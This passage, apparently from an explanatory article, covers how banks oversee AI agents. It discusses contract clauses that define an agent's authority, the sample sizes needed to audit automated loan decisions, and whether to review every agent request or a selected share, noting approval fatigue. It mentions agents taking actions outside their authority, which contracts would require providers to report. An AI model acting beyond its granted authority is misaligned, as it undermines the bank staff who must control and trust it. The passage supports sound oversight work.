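Mayer Brown recommends writing the agent's authority into the contract, including exactly when it must stop and ask a person. For higher-risk uses, the firm suggests that the parties could limit compensation to important breaches while requiring the provider to report every action outside the agent's authority. This seems sensible, since a harmless breach can be the first sign of a fault that later becomes expensive. But it is the firm's own advice, and small banks may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI provider.

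In September, the OCC also proposed new guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers, and on 13 November it extended the comment period, according to its list of 2026 bulletins. Banks that sign long contracts now should make sure they can change them later.

### How many finished decisions to sample

Instant loans leave most decisions without a human reviewer, so the bank needs to check a sample afterwards. Suppose auditors choose 300 decisions at random and find no errors. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

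0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

At 95% confidence, a sample of 300 decisions with no errors supports an error rate below 1%. Dividing three by the number of decisions in an error-free sample gives this upper limit approximately, so the auditors would need about 3,000 decisions without an error to support a rate below 0.1%. If they find one error among 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

These figures assume that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only a share s of the errors, the limit becomes

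Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / (n × s)

where n is the number of decisions in the clean sample.

| Share of errors that auditors recognise | Limit from 300 clean decisions | Clean decisions needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 20% | 5% | 1,500 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough |

A bank can estimate s with the same kind of test files it uses for reviewers. The estimate will probably be higher for misread incomes than for wrongful refusals, because an auditor can compare an income with a payslip but can often check a refusal only against the bank's own rules.

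An error rate that is acceptable on average can still be too high for one group. If a tenth of applicants belong to a minority, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. Finding no errors in those 30 decisions is evidence only that the group's error rate is below about 10%. To show that the rate is below about 1%, the bank would have to draw a separate sample of 300 from that group and find no errors.

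Random samples also often miss rare catastrophic errors. If one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. The bank should check the largest and most unusual transactions separately, and calculate the error rate only from the random sample. It should draw a new sample after any change to the model, its instructions or its data, because a clean result for the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

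### Approving everything or reviewing selectively

There are good reasons to have a person approve every consequential action. Nobody can list all of an agent's possible mistakes in advance, so a rule for selecting which cases to review will miss some, such as buying eggs for a café without a stove. Mistakes can also spread before anyone samples them, which is why the cheapest policy in Darapaneni and colleagues' example was to review nearly every action.

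Reviewing every decision can also be worthwhile when reviewers have time. The loan officers in Zhejiang, whose changes seem to have raised profits, each approved only about three loans per working day.

The case for selective review is that reviewers have limited attention. Greenberg Traurig warns that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight, and the bank officers Baer and Schnall studied showed signs of fatigue. An employee who gets hundreds of requests from an agent, nearly all of them harmless, may begin to approve them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The bank's records would still look reassuring because they show a human approval for every action.

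Limiting human review to the referral band also costs less. At $25 per review, as in the first section's example, checking all 1,200 daily loan applications would cost $30,000 a day. If 15% of them fall within the band, reviewing only those would cost $4,500.

Selective review works only if the rule selects the right cases. Suppose an agent makes 420 requests a day, 12 of them harmful, and one reviewer has 420 minutes a day to check them. Assume she catches 10% of the harmful requests she reviews if she spends one minute on each request, and 70% if she spends ten.

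| Policy | Requests reviewed | Harmful ones among them | Harmful ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 420 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Review a random tenth | 42 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Review a well-chosen tenth | 42 | 8 | 5.6 |

Reviewing a well-chosen tenth of requests catches almost five times as many harmful ones as reviewing everything, while reviewing a random tenth catches fewer than full review. With these numbers, the selection rule has to send the reviewer at least two of the 12 harmful requests to beat full review. A bank can estimate how many harmful requests its own rule finds by having staff carefully check a random sample of the requests the rule let through.

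The comparison treats all harmful requests as equally costly. If one of the 12 would empty an account and the others would each waste $50, the bank should review every request that could empty an account, no matter how few of those requests are harmful.

The two agents in the table suit different review policies. Having a person approve each of the 1,200 loan applications would require dozens of analysts and delay the loans, so selective review with sampling is more practical. If the renewal agent proposes 20 contracts a month and each takes 20 minutes to check, a buyer can read them all in less than seven hours. The bank could start by requiring approval for every renewal, then use the buyer's corrections to decide which ones the agent may later handle alone.
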